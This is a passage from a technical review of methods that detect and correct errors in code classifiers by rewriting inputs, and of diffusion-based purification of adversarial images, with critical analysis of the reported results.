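A table on the CodeImprove project page by Rathnasuriya and colleagues supports this reading. It compares Dissector with a version of CodeImprove without dropout. On vulnerability detection, their AUCs are identical to three decimal places for all three models: 0.850, 0.819 and 0.757. This match is expected if CodeImprove's score does not use the true label. Dissector scores each layer by the proportion between its leading probabilities. With two classes, that proportion is pₖ(a), which ranks inputs in the same order as 3pₖ(a) − 1. A score that used the true label would almost certainly have had a higher AUC than Dissector's. The full version adds dropout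 to the same formulas, so it probably does not use the label either. But anyone who implements the method should replace the printed condition with agreement between the two models.

The table below gives the range of AUCs over the three code classifiers.

| Validation score | Vulnerability detection | Defect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.455–0.574 | 0.494–0.595 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.507–0.519 | 0.561–0.571 |
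| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.613–0.624 | 0.607–0.616 |
| Hidden states without trained layers | 0.451–0.557 | 0.582–0.607 |
| Dissector | 0.757–0.850 | 0.828–0.889 |
| CodeImprove without dropout | 0.757–0.850 | 0.891–0.903 |
| CodeImprove | 0.781–0.876 | 0.909–0.924 |

Most of the improvement comes from the trained classifiers on intermediate layers. Adding dropout to them raised the AUC by at most 0.026.

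CodeImprove flagged 70.4% of the inputs that CodeBERT got wrong on vulnerability detection and 13.7% of those it got right. In a test set of 2,732 functions, that is about 717 and 235 inputs, so CodeBERT was wrong on about three in four flagged inputs. This proportion depends on how often the base model errs. If a model were right 98% of the time and CodeImprove flagged inputs at the same rates, it would flag nearly ten inputs the model got right for every one it got wrong.

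### Neighbours with renamed identifiers

CodeDenoise, a refiner for code classifiers, perturbs the input without changing the model. In *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023) adapted its validation step from randomized smoothing, a method for images that can also guarantee that small alterations won't change the answer. For code, the neighbours of an input are copies with different identifiers (the names of variables and functions).

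By default, CodeDenoise's validator makes as many copies of a program as the program has identifiers. In each copy, it replaces one randomly chosen identifier with a name from the model's vocabulary that does not already occur in the program. The base model then classifies the copies. If the most common label among them differs from the model's label for the original, the validator flags the original. Suppose a model labels a program with six identifiers "selection sort", but labels four of its six copies "bubble sort". CodeDenoise would treat the first label as a likely error and start replacing names that strongly influence the model.

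This check is conservative and can miss errors. If one misleading name out of six causes an error, on average only one copy in six loses that name, and most copies may well repeat the error. In tests on 18 classifiers, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of all errors and spoiled 0.09% of the right answers. Allowing up to five renamings per copy raised these rates to 26.08% and 0.29%. Making five times as many copies raised the correction rate to 25.99% without spoiling more right answers, but increased the average time per input from 0.48 to 1.63 seconds.

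The check gives a yes or no, so Tian and colleagues judged it by replacing it with DeepGini and measuring the effect on the whole system. DeepGini is a score that, like entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. With DeepGini, corrections fell from 21.91% to 16.91% of errors, and spoiled answers rose from 0.09% to 0.52%. DeepGini may have been at a disadvantage because they set its threshold on training data, where models tend to be more confident than on new inputs.

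When the check was removed and CodeDenoise refined every input to three defect-prediction classifiers, it turned 13.32% of the right answers wrong, compared with 0.28% when it refined only suspected errors. This happened because the refiner replaces identifiers until the model's answer changes, and changing a right answer makes it wrong. The whole run also took 5.10 hours instead of 3.03.

In a further test, Tian and colleagues simulated a perfect validator by using the true labels to select which inputs to refine. The refiner then corrected 40.67% of the errors, compared with 21.12% using the real validator. The real validator therefore missed about half of the errors that the refiner could have corrected. Refining every input would presumably have corrected the same 40.67%, since every error would have passed through the same refiner. But the three models were already right about 84% of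 the time, and refinement would have made some of those correct answers wrong. Accuracy would have gained 6.6 points from the corrections and lost 11.2 from the new errors.

Agreement among neighbours was much better at finding errors than at correcting them. When Tian and colleagues gave each flagged program the majority answer among its neighbours, they corrected 1.47% of the errors, while the full system corrected 20.92%. Defect prediction has four classes, so the majority answer can easily differ from the model's wrong answer and still be wrong.

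The check also flagged 90.59% of adversarial examples from ALERT, a test generator that fools code models by renaming identifiers. A name chosen to fool the model often stops fooling it when the surrounding names change. But ALERT was not designed to evade the check, and an attacker who knew about the check could look for names that still fool the model after further renaming.

### Models that generate code

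A generated program counts as correct if it passes the tests for the task. The model writes the program one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and its token probabilities describe how predictable the text is rather than how the program behaves. Rathnasuriya and Yang's study of input adaptation found AUCs of 0.466 to 0.666 for four standard scores with the same two 7B models on the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks.

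*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found similar results in a broader test of 17 scores on programs from four models with seven to eight billion weights. The best score for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no single score was best for every combination. The paper also tested six scores that are available before the model writes any code. These would suit a refiner well, because it could rewrite the prompt without first generating a failed answer. One of them reached an AUC of 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, but many other results were close to 0.5.

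A model can even be more confident in its wrong outputs than in its correct ones. On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. Only 6.5% of its programs passed, and none of the tenth in which it was most confident did. Calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed success rates, made the probabilities more realistic but hardly helped to tell passing programs from failing ones.

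The hidden states may hold more information. In CodeLlama and QwenCoder, the representations of failing programs were more spread out than those of passing ones in many middle and later layers. This fits the success of sub-models on classifiers, but Rathnasuriya and Yang did not use this difference to build a validation score.

The best results come from generating several programs and checking whether they do the same thing. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on two GPT-4o and three Gemini 2.5 models, which are more capable than the 7B models but no longer the newest. They generated ten extra programs for each task and had a language model judge which ones were functionally equivalent. One of their scores is the share of extra programs equivalent to the original. For another, they grouped equivalent programs and computed the entropy of the group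 sizes.

| Language | Agreement in function (AUC) | Token probabilities (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.826–0.867 | 0.554–0.797 |
| Java | 0.616–0.701 | 0.525–0.705 |
| SQL | 0.657–0.842 | 0.517–0.712 |

How equivalence is judged affects how well the uncertainty score predicts correctness. An earlier method for ordinary text uses a model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another. Applied to code, that model put nearly all programs in one group, and most of the resulting AUCs were close to 0.5. *Code-MUE* (2026) instead runs the programs and compares their behaviour, and reports correlations of up to −0.98 between its uncertainty score and correctness. Asking a model how sure it is takes less computation, but *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) found the stated confidence of small models unreliable.

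Checking for agreement in function requires several extra generations per task, although Bouchard and colleagues found that five samples worked almost as well as ten. The check also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Rathnasuriya and Yang propose slightly rephrasing or reordering the prompt and comparing the outputs, which is closer to CodeDenoise's check, but they have not yet reported measurements of this method.

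## Rewriting program code without changing what it does

After a validator flags a program, the refiner must find an equivalent version that the base model classifies correctly. CodeDenoise stops at the first new name that changes the model's prediction, while CodeImprove looks for the rewrite with the highest validity score.

### Replacing influential names

CodeDenoise dates from 2023 and edits only identifiers. It first estimates which of them influenced the answer most. The classifiers in question use attention, a mechanism by which each layer gives every token a weight. Tian and colleagues treat this weight as the token's contribution to the prediction. For token i they average the weights wᵢⱼ over the n layers:

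Wᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.

They then drop keywords and operators, and give each identifier the largest Wᵢ among its occurrences. The refiner works down the resulting ranking:

1. Mask the next identifier in the ranking.
2. Ask a fill-in model for a new name. If that name already occurs in the program, skip to the next identifier.
3. Replace every occurrence with the new name and run the base model.
4. If the predicted label has changed, return the new label and stop.
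5. Otherwise, keep the new name only if it lowered the base model's probability for the original label, and go back to step 1.

If the list runs out, the method keeps the original answer. The fill-in model is a copy of CodeBERT, which was pre-trained to predict masked tokens. Tian and colleagues train it further on the training programs that the base model classifies correctly, so that it suggests names typical of code the base model handles well.

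In one example, a classifier labels a Python bubble sort as "selection sort". Of the program's six identifiers, `a1_selection` receives the most attention. Replacing it with `count`, the fill-in model's suggestion, changes the label to "bubble sort". Replacing any of the other five identifiers does not correct the label. Replacing `a1_selection` with any of 20 random names doesn't either, and some of those names produce a different wrong label.

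The 18 classifiers in the main experiment came from three pre-trained models and six data sets. CodeDenoise changed 1.58 identifiers on average. Tian and colleagues also replaced individual steps with simpler ones:

| Version | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| CodeDenoise | 21.91% | 0.09% |
| Random choice of identifier | 14.65% | 0.41% |
| Fill-in model without the extra training | 15.50% | 0.34% |
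| Random new names | 10.84% | 0.52% |

All four versions stop when the label changes, so the differences come from which names they replace and with what.

The correction rate across classifiers ranged from 5.12% on a task with 1,000 classes of C++ programs to 40.91% on authorship attribution, which means identifying who wrote a program. The authorship test set had only 132 programs. The model got 22 of them wrong, and nine of those were corrected.

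Tian and colleagues also compared CodeDenoise with ordinary fine-tuning. They trained each classifier further on half of its test set and evaluated both methods on the other half. Fine-tuning corrected 9.55% of the errors and CodeDenoise 22.39%. Average accuracy was 91.1% before either method, 91.4% after fine-tuning and 93.0% with CodeDenoise. The extra training set was small, though. For one task, it added about 5,200 programs to the 41,581 the classifier had already been trained on.

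### Searching through fifteen kinds of rewrite

CodeImprove, from 2025, also changes the structure of the code. Rathnasuriya and colleagues use 15 operators:

| Part of the program | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| Names | rename functions and variables |
| Loops | `for` to `while`; `while` to `for`; `do` to `while` |
| Branches | `else if` to a nested `if`; the reverse; `switch` to `else if` |
| Expressions | `a < b` to `b > a`; `i++` to `i = i+1`; `i += 1` to `i = i+1`; `0` to `8-8` |
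| Statements | `int b = 0;` to `int b; b = 0;`; insert code that never runs; reorder independent statements; delete comments and debugging prints |

The search starts by applying each operator to the flagged program wherever it fits. It ranks the resulting versions by validity score and keeps the better half. It then applies a sequence of operators to each survivor, adds a random rewrite for variety and scores everything again. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round. The search ends after three rounds, or earlier if a version passes the validator's threshold. If no version passes, the system keeps the base model's answer to the original program.

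In one example, CodeBERT labelled a program "no defect" although its true label was "wrong output". The program's validity score was 0.0221, below the threshold of 0.2. CodeImprove split declarations, reordered statements and rewrote a comparison and an increment. The score rose to 0.7377, and CodeBERT changed its label to "wrong output".

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagged errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
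|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 62.74% | 71.52% | 39.9% | 2.6% |
| | RoBERTa | 61.56% | 68.81% | 36.2% | 1.96% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 62.40% | 65.26% | 23.1% | 1.9% |
| Defect prediction | CodeBERT | 81.98% | 84.53% | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| | RoBERTa | 80.02% | 82.91% | 32.2% | 1.0% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 81.91% | 83.45% | 27.2% | 1.4% |

The largest gain, 8.78 points, cut CodeBERT's error rate on vulnerability detection by about a quarter. The paper's abstract mentions a relative improvement of 51.28%, but that figure is the gain divided by the gap between training and test accuracy. Another table in the paper gives the share of correct answers made wrong in the first row as 4.5% instead of 2.6%, but only 2.6% fits the reported accuracy.

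Simpler searches did much worse. For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, random search reached 64.86% and hill climbing, which makes one improving change at a time, reached 63.79%. Both stop early, so trying fewer versions may explain part of the difference. The number of operators mattered less. In the same setting, renaming plus one random operator corrected 37.6% of the flagged errors, nearly as many as all 15 operators. The difference was larger on defect prediction, where renaming plus one operator corrected 26.1% and all 15 corrected 32.8%.

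Rathnasuriya and colleagues conclude that CodeImprove outperforms CodeDenoise, but the defect prediction results they compare are percentages of different totals. With CodeBERT, CodeImprove corrected 32.8% of the errors it flagged, while CodeDenoise corrected 20.45% of all errors. CodeImprove flagged 57.9% of the errors, so it corrected about 19% of the total. With GraphCodeBERT, the same conversion gives about 15% for CodeImprove, against 28.37% for CodeDenoise. CodeDenoise also turned fewer correct predictions into errors. The two studies trained their base models separately, so the comparison is only approximate, but it doesn't favour CodeImprove.

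It is also unclear how the renaming operator would work at run time. According to the project page by Rathnasuriya and colleagues, the operator masks each identifier in turn and measures how far the model's output for label y falls. It then picks the replacement name that gives the highest output. The page defines y as the true label, which a deployed refiner would not have. If y is instead the predicted label, the operator would favour names that strengthen the suspect answer. Anyone who wants to deploy the operator would need to check the released code, which may show which label it uses.

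### Shifting the internal representation

A classifier represents a program internally as a vector h, a long list of numbers. A latent change is an edit made directly to h instead of to the code.

In their 2026 study of input adaptation, Rathnasuriya and Yang describe following the gradient of the validity score V, within a limit meant to preserve the input's meaning. One step of such a method has the form

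h ← h + η ∇V(h), with ‖h − h₀‖ ≤ ρ,

where h₀ is the original vector, η is the step size and ρ is the largest permitted shift. The paper states the principle in words and does not give η, ρ or the layer at which the shift takes place.

On vulnerability detection, the shift raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 63.36% to 76.75% and GraphCodeBERT's from 62.99% to 68.32%. Rewriting reached 71.52% and 65.26%, respectively. The shift took seconds per input, while rewriting took most of a minute. The rewriting results are identical to those in the CodeImprove paper, but the starting accuracies are about 0.6 points higher, so the figures may not all come from the same runs.

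It is unclear how following this gradient corrects an answer. If V were simply the model's confidence, and the model gave "vulnerable" a probability of 0.6, raising V would increase that probability and leave the answer unchanged. To reach "safe", h would have to pass through the point where both labels have a probability of 0.5, where confidence is lowest. V must therefore depend on something besides confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang propose two other measures, disagreement among altered copies of the model and distance from typical members of each class, but they don't say which they used in this experiment.

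They also report that both methods preserved the program's behaviour, which they confirmed by comparing outputs. This check means little for a latent change, because the source code never changes. The shifted vector needs to still represent a program with the same correct label, and running the original program can't test whether it does.

### Rewrites that change the program or its evidence

Rewriting rules published as safe often change what the code does. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) checked up to 20 rewritten functions for each of 39 such rules from four earlier projects, and found that 23 of the rules changed the code's behavior. One rule moved the definition of a loop counter into the first of two loops, leaving the counter undefined in the second.

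Renaming identifiers is among the safer rewrites, under certain conditions. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) rename only identifiers defined inside the snippet, change every reference to them, and exclude programs that look up names at run time. The first restriction matters because a function taken out of a larger project often calls functions defined elsewhere, and renaming such a call would break it.

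Several of CodeImprove's operators are more likely to change what the code does. The published template for turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop moves the increment to the end of the loop body. If the body contains a `continue` statement, which jumps to the next pass, the new loop skips the increment and may never end. Unless CodeImprove handles this case separately, the rewrite can introduce a timeout, which is one of the four labels in defect prediction.

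Two examples on the project page fail in this way. They replace `t--` with `t = t-1` in a loop condition. In C, `t--` gives the value of `t` before the subtraction, while `t = t-1` gives the value after it. The loop ends when the value is zero, so if `t` starts at 3, the original loop runs three times and the new one twice. If `t` is the number of test cases, as is common in programming contests, the rewritten program skips the last one. Rathnasuriya and colleagues present both examples as successful corrections because the new prediction matches the original program's label. Measuring accuracy alone cannot reveal this mistake, because it compares the prediction with the old label even when the rewritten program should have a different one.

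Deleting print statements is risky for the same task. The labels in the defect data come from running each program on CodeChef, a programming contest site where programs print their answers. If the refiner deletes a required `printf` as if it were a debugging message, a correct program will produce wrong output. Deleting a real debugging message can also change the label, because the extra printed line may be what made the output wrong.

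Authorship attribution is different because an author's choice of names is part of the evidence. Renaming a variable doesn't change who wrote the program, so it satisfies the formal condition for a meaning-preserving change, but it removes some of that evidence. Hort and colleagues point out that researchers use the same kinds of rewrite to disguise authorship, and two of the four projects they drew on were about authorship. CodeDenoise corrected 23% to 41% of the authorship errors and didn't turn any correct answers into errors, perhaps because it changed only about 1.5 names per program, which removes much less evidence than renaming everything would.

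For vulnerability detection, a rewrite must preserve behaviour on the rare inputs that trigger the flaw, which ordinary tests may not include. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, use unusually thorough checks. They rebuild the software, run its own tests, and compare outputs on inputs collected during 48 hours of fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs). They also confirm that a known crashing input still crashes the rewritten version. A refiner cannot do this last check at run time, because nobody yet knows whether the program has a vulnerability.

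### Noisy inputs or flipped labels

Tian and colleagues call the names that CodeDenoise replaces "noise" and attribute many errors to them. The name `a1_selection` in the bubble sort fits this description, since it would mislead a human reader too. A corrected answer is weaker evidence that the replaced name was noise, because CodeDenoise keeps replacing names until the label changes, which is also how test generators such as CODA produce errors. When CodeDenoise refined every program in the defect data, it also replaced names that had supported correct predictions.

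CodeImprove's successes fit the noise explanation even less well. Some of its corrections followed rewrites that add clutter, such as replacing `b == 0` with `b == (910 - 910)`. The experiment by Hort and colleagues also suggests that rewriting alone does not remove noise from an input. They applied the 16 rules that passed their checks to the same vulnerability data and had two classifiers judge the rewritten functions. The predicted label changed in 49% of cases. Combining the predictions for the original and rewritten functions lowered the accuracy of the better classifier, VulBERTa, from 64.71% to at best 52.49%. Always giving the more common label would have scored about 54%.

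In a task with only two labels, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. A useful comparison is therefore a system that flips every flagged answer and rewrites nothing. If A is the original accuracy, d the share of errors flagged and m the share of right answers flagged, this system has an accuracy of

A(1 − m) + (1 − A)d.

The last column below is a calculation from CodeImprove's published detection rates, not a result that Rathnasuriya and colleagues reported.

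| Model | Original accuracy | Rewriting | Latent shift | Flipping every flagged answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 62.7% | 71.5% | 76.8% | 80.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.6% | 68.8% | not tested | 75.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 62.4% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 72.0% |

Flipping does better than rewriting and latent shifts for every model with a reported result. The validator alone could therefore account for the whole gain on vulnerability detection.

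Rewriting may still add some information about which flagged answers are wrong. CodeImprove flagged 717 wrong and 235 right answers from CodeBERT, and rewriting corrected about 286 of the wrong ones and spoiled about 45 of the right ones. About 86% of its changes were therefore corrections, compared with 75% if the system had flipped every flagged answer. That difference could matter where spoiling a right answer does serious harm. But a stricter validator threshold might be just as selective without any rewriting, and the paper does not test this.

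The calculated 80.4% also casts doubt on the detection rates. Flipping flagged answers amounts to a new vulnerability classifier, built from CodeBERT's layers and the same training data. Hort and colleagues list published results on this data set from CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for code models, and the best is 69.29%. The intermediate layers may contain useful information that the final layer loses, but an 11-point advantage is surprising. The validity score may also have somehow used the test labels. The agreement between CodeImprove and Dissector does not rule this out, since the same leak could have affected both. Independent replication would be the best way to find out.

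With more than two labels, a changed answer can still be wrong. CodeDenoise corrected 20.19% of CodeBERT's errors on the C++ task with 1,000 classes, where a random new label would almost never be right. This is better evidence that choosing names carefully helps. But the refiner lowers the probability of the model's first choice, so the new answer will often be its second choice, which may well be correct. A fair comparison would give each flagged program its second most likely label. Tian and colleagues instead tested a majority vote among renamed copies, which corrected very few errors.

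### How far the results apply to current models

CodeBERT and its relatives are small classifiers from around 2020. CodeDenoise needs a model's attention weights and CodeImprove needs its intermediate layers, and users normally can't get either from a commercial model. Rathnasuriya and Yang list support for commercial models among their long-term plans. We therefore can't assume the measured gains apply to current systems, though these systems are still sensitive to the form of the code.

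Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of short Python programs. When they replaced the identifiers with common but unrelated names, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 99.24% to 98.37%. GPT-5.2 also lost about 20 percentage points when only the programs' inputs changed.

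Zhu and colleagues tested newer systems, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2, as agents that search whole code bases for vulnerabilities. An agent succeeded if it produced an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 63.3% on the original code to 45.0% under six standard rewrites, which included renaming, removing comments and inserting code that never runs. These three rewrites are also CodeImprove operators, so applying them indiscriminately could make a current agent less reliable.

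The rate fell further, to 36.8%, when the rewrites imitated programmers' ordinary edits, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function. Similar edits occur in real projects. The agent found a vulnerability in one version of the networking library Mongoose but missed it in the next, where a programmer had moved two function calls into separate files.

An obvious refinement for language models is to replace all names in the code with neutral ones such as `var0`. Shen and colleagues measured the effect of this, although mostly on older models. When GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether a description matched a piece of code, its accuracy was 88.3% with the original names, 79.7% with neutral names and 67.9% with names taken from an unrelated program. Neutral names would thus raise accuracy by 11.8 points on misleadingly named code and lower it by 8.6 points on ordinary code. By these figures,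 renaming everything would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 42% of programs had misleading names. When names were misleading, telling the model to neutralise them itself before answering also helped, but less than replacing them beforehand.

Average accuracy can also rise even when a model makes many new errors. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) covers models that write checks for hardware designs. Switching to neutral names raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points, but 19.5% of its previously correct results became wrong.

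Changing the format of the input has similarly mixed effects. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B trained on C and C++ text received Java programs as syntax trees, which show the code's grammatical structure. This corrected 37.2% of its false alarms. In the model without that training, syntax trees raised the share of safe programs classified as vulnerable from 76.3% to 99.9%.

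A language model could also serve as the refiner and rewrite the code before analysing it, but it may fail to remove the misleading parts. In the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed deliberately obscured code but left wrong but plausible names in the result. Zhu and colleagues tested rewriting more directly by telling GPT-5.6 Sol which transformation they had applied and letting it rewrite the code first. This recovered 25.9 points of success on the standard rewrites but only 3.5 points on those modelled on ordinary programming. A deployed refiner would have a harder task because nobody would tell it what had changed.

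## Cleaning adversarial images with a generative model

Photographs have no list of safe rewrites like the one for code, so a refiner for adversarial images needs another way to determine what it may change. Purification uses a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples resembling its training data. The model removes an adversarial alteration by mapping the input back towards ordinary data.

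Simple preprocessing, such as compression or blurring, applies the same rule whatever the picture shows. Feature squeezing, for example, reduces the number of colour levels and then replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. The median removes an isolated dark pixel whether it is an attacker's noise or a bird's eye. A generative model trained on photographs of birds can in principle keep the eye and remove the noise. But it can also draw something that was never there, as when the test generators turned one digit into another.

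Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, introduced purification with PixelCNN, a model that gives the probability of each pixel value based on the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. An exact search would take too long, so it goes through the pixel values in order and sets each one to the most probable value within that distance of the original. If the distance is too small, the attacker's changes may remain, and if it is too large, the content of the image may change. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest attack in the study from 32% to 70%.

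*Defense-GAN* (2018) uses a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. The method uses gradient descent from several random starting points to find the z whose G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input. This removes anything in the input that the generator cannot produce, which may include real detail.

### Adding noise and removing it

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise step by step. During training, an algorithm adds a known amount of noise to a clean image, and the network learns to recover the original. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start from the attacked image instead. Their method, DiffPure, is the usual reference point for later work:

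1. Choose a noise level t\* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise).
2. Shrink the pixel values of the input slightly and add random noise.
3. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in small steps, from t\* back to 0.
4. Give the result to the unmodified base model.

For an attacked image xₐ, the second step computes

x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · n, with α = exp(−∫₀^t\* β(s) ds).

Here n is a list of independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and β is a schedule that sets how fast the noise grows. In the third step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction that would make the noisy image more probable. The method moves the image slightly in that direction, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so a noise level of 0.1 takes 100 steps.

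They chose t\* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 images with alterations of up to 8/255. In the standard schedule for this type of model, β rises from 0.1 to 20, which makes α about 0.90. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, so an alteration of 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 shrinks to about 7.6. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 41 steps, so it is typically more than five times as large as the alteration to any single pixel value.

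The alteration can still survive the second step, because the noise in each value is independent of the rest, whereas the attacker chooses all 3,072 changes together. Suppose a network adds up the pixel values, using a plus sign wherever the attacker raised a value and a minus sign wherever the attacker lowered one. The alteration then contributes up to 3,072 × 7.6, or about 23,000, to the total. The noise mostly cancels out and typically contributes 41 × √3,072, or about 2,300. The method therefore depends on the denoiser removing the alteration as if it were noise.

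With a standard classifier, DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The best network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.24% robust accuracy. In later tests with a stronger attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 51.25%.

The noise level involves a compromise. Nie and colleagues also tried an attack that replaces the purifier with a simpler approximation when computing gradients. Raising t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy under this attack from 77.43% to 81.40%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%. They also prove a bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original:

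‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^2γ − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂, with γ = ½ ∫₀^t\* β(s) ds.

Here x̂ is the purified image, δ is the alteration, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The inequality holds with high probability, and C₁ depends on the probability chosen. The last two terms grow with t\*, which is a reason to keep the noise low. The first term, the size of the original alteration, is the same at every noise level, so the bound never falls below it. The bound limits the damage purification can do but does not show that purification helps. It is also loose, since at t\* = 0.1 with the standard schedule, the middle term alone allows an average difference of about 60 steps per pixel value.

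### Purification as optimisation

*FlowPure* (2025) distinguishes purifiers that add and remove noise from those that search for a more likely image. A search of this kind starts from Bayes' rule. If x is the unknown clean image and xₐ the attacked one, then

p(x | xₐ) ∝ p(x) · p(xₐ | x).

The best guess at x is the image that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns this into minimising

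−log p(xₐ | x) − log p(x).

The first term is small if an attacker could plausibly have altered x into xₐ, so it keeps x close to xₐ. The second is small if x looks like an ordinary image. If the alteration were Gaussian noise, the first term would be proportional to the squared distance ‖x − xₐ‖², apart from an additive constant.

Diffusion models do not directly provide p(x). Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, replace the second term with a denoising error. They add noise to the candidate image x, denoise it with the diffusion model D, and measure how far the result is from x. A small error suggests that x is typical of the training data. The full objective becomes

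E ‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ ‖x − xₐ‖²,

where E is an average over random noise n and noise levels σ, and λ sets the importance of staying close to the input.

For example, suppose an input pixel has the value 128, while the denoiser always outputs 120 at that position. The objective for this pixel is (x − 120)² + λ(x − 128)². With λ = 0 the best value is 120, with λ = 1 it is 124, and with λ = 3 it is 126. A low λ removes more of the alteration, but if 128 was the true value, it also removes real detail.

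Zhang and colleagues found that without the closeness term, clean and robust accuracy both fell sharply after many optimisation steps, because the image drifted towards what is most typical under the diffusion model. They also found that with the squared distance, clean accuracy stayed high but robust accuracy dropped, and the result depended heavily on λ. One likely reason is that xₐ contains the alteration, so a term that pulls the answer towards xₐ also brings back the alteration.

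Their method, Score-Opt, compares denoised versions of the two images instead:

E [ ‖D(x + σn₁) − x‖² + ‖D(x + σn₁) − D(xₐ + σn₂)‖² ].

The search starts at x = xₐ. Each step picks a random noise level, computes the gradient of this objective and adjusts the image. A second version optimises the noisy image and then denoises it in one step. About five steps were enough, although each takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary denoising step.

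On CIFAR-10, the second version had a clean accuracy of 93.44% and a robust accuracy of 90.59% under the attack that approximates the purifier. Under PGD with gradients averaged over many random runs, the method's robust accuracy was only 67.68%. Zhang and colleagues approximated the purifier's gradient in that attack too, so even the lower figure may be too high.

Purification has the advantage of not requiring the diffusion model or the classifier to train on a particular attack. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. A network trained against pixel-value changes of up to 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 3.13%, compared with 93.36% for Score-Opt. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on the same type of attack with a different classifier, and its robust accuracy was only 55.0%.

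An attacker's alteration isn't Gaussian noise, so a better model of it might improve the closeness term. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, train a second diffusion model on adversarial alterations. Their method, AAOpt, minimises

−log p(x) − λ log q(x − xₐ),

where q is the second model's estimate of how likely the difference between the purified image and the input is. If that difference looks like something an attack would produce, the objective falls. In their later tests under averaged-gradient PGD, AAOpt reached 85.12%, while the better version of Score-Opt reached 65.62%. But AAOpt gives up some of purification's independence from particular attacks, because someone has to generate attacks to train q. *NAPPure* (2025) also combines an image term with a term for the alteration, and extends the objective to alterations that do more than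 add a number to each pixel value.

### Combining fine and coarse denoising

A diffusion model gives different answers at different noise levels. With a little noise, it preserves details but may preserve part of the alteration as well. With a lot of noise, it removes more of the alteration but smooths away details that identify the class. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, use both results in one optimisation. In the version with two noise levels, each iteration works as follows:

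1. Add a small amount of noise to the current image and denoise it to get the fine view u_f.
2. Add more noise to the same image and denoise it to get the coarse view u_c.
3. Compute the target u_c + γ(u_f − u_c), where γ is the guidance strength.
4. Move the current image towards the target.

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used 20 iterations and γ = 1.4. This objective has no separate term for keeping the image close to the input. The image stays close because the search starts at the input and takes a limited number of steps.

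The target equals γu_f + (1 − γ)u_c. When γ is below 1, the target is a weighted average of the two views, and when γ is 1, it is the fine view alone. When γ is above 1, the coarse view has a negative weight, so the target exaggerates whatever is in the fine view but not in the coarse one. For example, if a pixel's value is 130 in the fine view and 120 in the coarse view, γ = 1.5 produces a target of 135.

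Wesego and Rooshenas varied γ on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under averaged-gradient PGD. The table includes two limits on the attack. One is the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, and the other restricts the Euclidean length of the whole alteration to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The last column adds a consistency term, which penalises disagreement between the two views.

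| γ | Weights of fine and coarse views | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 | Length 0.5, with consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 82.28% | 73.56% | 57.48% | 75.51% |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | 85.73% | 79.55% | 61.00% | 79.42% |
| 1.0 | 1, 0 | 91.46% | 85.93% | 63.40% | 85.28% |
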